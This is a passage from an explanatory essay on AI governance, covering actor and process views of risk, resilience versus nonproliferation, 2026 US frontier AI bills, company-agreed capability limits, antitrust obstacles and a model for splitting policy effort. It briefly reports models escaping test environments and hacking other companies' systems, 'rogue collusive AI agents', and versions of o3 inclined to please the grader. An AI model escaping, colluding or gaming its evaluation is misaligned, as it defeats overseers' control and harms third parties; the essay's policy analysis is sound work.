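On the actor view, the most important rules apply to the few companies able to build the strongest systems. If one system with the wrong goals could win a conflict with people, governments should test powerful systems before anyone relies on them. Testing has to come before a company uses a system internally, because a system that runs the company's research could do harm without ever being sold. Governments should also limit how capable systems become until the tests are good enough, and be ready to order a pause. Company boards need a way to act on honest warnings about losing control.

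On the process view, the organisations that use AI matter at least as much as its developers, and governments should try to reduce the pressures that make those organisations hand decisions to AI. Besides requiring every firm to introduce human review at the same time, parliament in the twenty-year country could have given citizens shares in automated firms, so that people who no longer earned wages still had an income. Shares might protect citizens better than a state income, because a minister can cut a payment more easily than confiscate property. Parliament could also have kept enough human officials that the state would struggle to function if they refused an order.

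People who hold the process view differ on policy. Kulveit and colleagues would limit AI's authority, while Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to help useful AI spread. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend funding training, open public data and a more reliable electricity grid, which private companies tend to underfund. They also recommend stronger safety nets and possibly taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. Limiting AI's authority and spreading its use can be compatible, because using AI to read hospital scans takes little influence away from patients, although using it to draft laws may take a lot away from citizens.

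### Accidents, misuse and structural risk

Allan Dafoe distinguishes three ways AI can cause harm. In an accident, a system does something that its developers and users did not intend, such as ordering a fatal dose for a hospital patient. In misuse, a person uses a system to do wrong, such as forging prescriptions. **Structural risk** is the danger that AI changes people's incentives and circumstances in a harmful way, even if every system works and nobody means any harm. For example, every hospital might stop training junior doctors because AI is cheaper, and ten years later no one could check the AI's work.

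A powerful AI that pursued the wrong goals would count as an accident in this scheme, because nobody intended the harm. Misuse is the main concern under the tool view, and structural risk is the main concern under the process view. But one kind of harm can lead to another, as when a race between companies leads them to shorten safety tests and release a faulty system.

Ordinary safety law deals badly with structural risk because it depends on identifying a faulty product or a guilty person. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related point by comparing transport with social media. When a car's brakes fail, investigators can usually trace the crash to the manufacturer, whose reputation suffers at once. Even so, it took decades for people to hold car manufacturers responsible for safety. Researchers still disagree about what harm social media has done, and regulators have been slow to act. A citizen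 of the twenty-year country who wanted to sue over lost influence would have no defendant, because every firm and ministry had acted lawfully.

### When effort meets resistance

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that history is not simply the sum of what everyone tries to do. When people push in one direction, the system around them may push back with equal, weaker or stronger force. One of his examples is how fast the German and Japanese economies recovered after the Second World War.

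The lake with sixteen fishing boats shows how resistance can cancel an effort. Suppose one owner quits fishing to spare the fish. The other fifteen boats now catch 5 tonnes each, and a boat costs only 4 tonnes to run, so a newcomer can make a profit. A sixteenth boat arrives and the catch returns to what it was, so the owner has given up a livelihood without sparing any fish. The council that issued ten licences succeeded because no newcomer could replace a boat that left.

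An AI company that pauses alone is like the owner who sells up. Its rivals can hire its staff and serve its customers, and if they are less careful, the pause might make matters worse. Given this argument, we would expect decisions like Anthropic's in February to drop its unilateral pledges to pause. A company can still do useful things that rivals have no reason to undo. For example, if it publishes a better way to detect deception in models, competitors can adopt the method without spending much.

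Dafoe advises putting effort where it will have a lasting effect. Critics say that talk of unstoppable forces discourages citizens from imagining anything else, but he thinks a naive picture of what is possible also serves people badly. However, his argument doesn't provide a way to predict how strong the resistance will be, and a company that wants to avoid a sacrifice can always claim that it would be useless. A fair test is to ask who would gain by replacing whatever the company gave up, and what it would take to stop them.

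### Resilience or nonproliferation?

Narayanan and Kapoor divide policies on dangerous AI into nonproliferation and resilience. Nonproliferation limits who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls on chips, or bans on publishing a model's weights. Resilience prepares society to absorb and recover from shocks, whatever their source.

Their case for resilience starts from the fact that a model may not be able to tell what its user intends. Someone who asks for a persuasive email might be planning a sale or a fraud, and could word the request the same way for either. The developer must then choose between frustrating honest users by blocking such requests and helping some criminals by allowing them. Email filters and secure browsers work better, because they catch fraudulent messages whoever wrote them. Similarly, checks on orders for synthetic DNA make a biological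 attack harder whether the attacker learned the method from an AI or a library.

They also think nonproliferation would fail in practice. Many organisations know how to build capable models, training is getting cheaper, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they estimate that openly available models trail the best ones by months at most, so restrictions would have to become ever harsher to keep working. Successful nonproliferation would also create a risk, because if most software relied on a few permitted models, one flaw could affect all of it. Computer worms spread so widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

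The history of computer security supports part of this argument. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no unaided person could match, and the makers of these tools released them freely. Defenders used the same tools to test their own systems, and had better access to those systems than attackers did. But for a time, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites, and the essay accepts that earlier government action might have reduced the damage.

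Kapoor and Narayanan blame governments' lack of investment in resilience on the difficulty of ordinary policymaking. Resilience needs money from legislatures and cooperation among many agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily, and voters may find it satisfying to see the burden fall on the companies that created the risk. Their programme has a serious weakness, because it depends on the kind of coordination that they say the American government does badly.

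The AI Futures Project expects such defences to fail once AI is far above human level. It also doubts that cautious institutions will give everyone time to prepare, because the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. For example, while hospitals hesitated over AI tools for predicting sepsis, doctors started asking ChatGPT. One study found that 76% of doctors had used it in making clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals.

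The two sides also disagree about how to treat a danger that may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until better measurements ruled this out. They say nuclear war is different because more observation is unlikely to settle how likely it is. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. It adds that in March 2020 some people dismissed the new coronavirus because predicting a pandemic still required unproven assumptions.

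The coronavirus example shows that waiting for proof can do harm, but it doesn't show how much to restrict AI in the meantime. The disagreement on that question is narrower than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor list many measures that they think would help whatever AI turns out to be like, including research on risks, early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They admit that some of their other proposals, such as publishing model weights and having several competing regulators, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course.

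Nonproliferation also fits the actor view less well than both sides tend to assume. If the danger comes from a system's own goals, the first company to build it can cause a catastrophe by itself, and keeping the system from everyone else doesn't help. A government could watch fewer developers more easily, but it would still have to stop them from building something they couldn't control. The actor view therefore supports limits on the leading companies more strongly than limits on how widely their technology spreads.

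### The proposals of 2026

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems), but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would let states keep their own stronger laws.

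| Proposal | Main idea | View it mostly presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Actor view |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testers inside companies, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Actor view, with a remedy for the race |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and a power to block models, without binding federal safety standards | Compatible with either |
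| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Limits that AI companies agree among themselves | Actor view |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which independent organisations evaluate AI models. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had warned in September that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", a phrase that fits the actor view. But he also blamed Congress for letting social media companies regulate themselves, so part of his argument is about companies' incentives.

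Kapoor and Narayanan would probably count this licensing as an extraordinary intervention. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal government. A licensing law passed by Congress follows normal procedure, but it acts before harm occurs. It also burdens companies that aren't responsible for the harm if the danger comes from criminals misusing the tools they made, though a company is the right one to restrain if the danger comes from the model it built.

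The SAFE AI Act would go further by putting government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, could limit how fast a company's models improve or how many resources go into developing them, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that this amounts to a power to ban fully automated AI research.

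According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), one reason for the bill is that models have escaped from test environments and hacked other companies' systems. That concern belongs to the actor view, but a limit on growth would also ease the race, because all American developers would have to slow down together. The bill would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Liability would give companies a reason to prevent accidents, but it would do little about structural harm, which often can't be traced to a particular action.

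The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, it would make as much progress in those 18 months as it used to make in three years.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the July version as mainly a way to make developers' work visible through transparency reports, independent audits and incident reports. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour such measures. The July version applied its basic duties to any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years had to publish a safety framework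 and undergo an annual audit.

These thresholds spare small companies, and they suit the actor view, which expects danger from a few developers. But they can miss dangerous models, because computing power alone is a poor guide to danger. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

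None of the three bills would do much about wages, who owns automated firms or how much the state depends on its citizens. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that people who fear extinction from AI tend to favour central control. The bills fit that argument, though Congress may simply find it easier to regulate a few companies than to reform the tax system.

### Limits that companies set together

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

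An agreed limit needs an agreed measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *n* words or word fragments, it is:

perplexity = (1 ÷ the probability the model gave to the whole passage)^(1/*n*)

If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. A better model gives correct words higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. Under a limit, a company's models could not go below a set perplexity until the company had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

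Four days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on this measure and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected such a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

This would be a new form of Dafoe's resistance. Companies would keep competing, but would shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which the limit didn't measure. The result could be worse than no limit, because reinforcement learning also made versions of o3 more inclined to please the grader. A combination of several measures would be harder to evade. So would a limit on total computing power for all kinds of training, although more efficient methods would gradually weaken it.

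### How competition law gets in the way

Companies that agree to produce less can usually charge more, so courts applying competition law treat such agreements with suspicion. An agreement to slow down AI for safety can look much the same from outside. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

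Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, but Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable because companies could use a safety agreement to keep out new competitors.

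Someone who fears what an AI system might do wants its developers to stop together, but competition law makes it risky for them even to discuss stopping. A historical process thus obstructs a remedy aimed at actors, even if none of the companies wants a race.

One partial solution is the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which senators and representatives from both parties introduced in July. It would let companies share information about security threats and coordinate their responses. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) describes protections against anti-competitive behaviour, and a supporter quoted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) welcomed the removal of antitrust barriers to sharing such information. The bill is mainly about attacks from outside, such as foreign rivals copying American models, and sharing warnings about attacks is a much smaller step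 than agreeing not to build something.

A government can avoid the problem by setting the limit itself, since companies that obey a law don't need a private agreement. The earlier example of two companies shows how large the penalty for breaking the law would need to be. For each company, building a dangerous AI was worth 2 more than holding back if its rival held back, and 6 more if its rival built one.

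| Penalty for building | What each company does |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Builds, whatever its rival does |
| Between 2 and 6 | Holds back only if it trusts its rival to do the same |
| More than 6 | Holds back, whatever its rival does |

A modest penalty therefore makes trust useful, and a large one makes it unnecessary. But the penalty must also be likely. If inspectors catch only half of violations, the fine must be more than 12 to have the same effect as a certain penalty of 6, and a foreign company may not face the fine at all. That is one reason more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July, Pacing the Frontier. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development.

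### How to split the effort

A government or foundation that isn't sure which view is right has to divide its money and staff between the work each view calls for. Some work, such as requiring companies to report incidents, helps under both views and should come first. For the rest, a simple calculation can show what the best split depends on.

Suppose *p* is the probability that the actor view is right and 1 − *p* the probability that the process view is. A share *x* of the effort goes to actor-centred work, such as testing models, and the rest to process-centred work, such as spreading ownership. Let *a* and *b* stand for how tractable each kind of work is, meaning how much a given effort achieves. Suppose also that returns diminish with the square root of effort, so that doubling the benefit takes four times the effort. Then:

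expected benefit = *p* × *a* × √*x* + (1 − *p*) × *b* × √(1 − *x*)

At the best split, moving a little effort from one kind of work to the other gains nothing. This happens when:

*x* = (*pa*)² ÷ [(*pa*)² + ((1 − *p*)*b*)²]

If the actor view has a 60% chance of being right and both kinds of work are equally tractable, *x* is 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. If process-centred work is twice as tractable, *x* is 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.64), or 36%.

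| Chance that the actor view is right | Tractability of process-centred work, compared with actor-centred work | Share for actor-centred work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 50% |
| 60% | Equal | 69% |
| 80% | Equal | 94% |
| 60% | Twice as high | 36% |
| 60% | Half as high | 90% |

Tractability matters as much as probability, which is why Dafoe's warning is important. Because benefit grows with the square root of effort, resistance that cancels three-quarters of all process-centred effort would halve its benefit. The best split would then be the one in the table's bottom row. Resistance can also weaken actor-centred work, as when a company pauses alone.

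Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, but no similar record exists for AI catastrophe, and personal estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. The 60% here is not a measurement. Still, the exact split matters less than the table might suggest. With *p* at 60%, an even split achieves 98% of the best possible benefit if the two kinds of work are equally tractable, and 99% if process-centred work is twice as tractable. Putting everything into actor-centred work achieves only 83% and 60% in the same two cases.

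Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, that a policy can make things worse, is more serious because the formula leaves out that possibility. Suppose actor-centred work concentrates power in a few companies and, if the process view is right, does half as much harm as it would have done good under the actor view. With *p* at 60% and equal tractability, the expected value of that work falls from 0.6√*x* to 0.4√*x*, and its best share falls from 69% to 50%. A licensing law that also kept the market open to new companies would avoid some of this loss.

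The answer changes again if both dangers are real and a good outcome requires dealing with both. The question is then no longer which view is right, so *p* drops out. If the chance of success on each danger is proportional to the square root of the effort, and the two are independent, the chance of succeeding at both is proportional to:

√*x* × √(1 − *x*)

This is highest when *x* is one half, however tractable each kind of work is. If the outcome is instead only as good as the weaker of the two efforts, the less tractable problem needs more effort. If process-centred work is twice as tractable, actor-centred work needs four times as much effort to reach the same standard, so it should get 80% of the effort instead of 36%.
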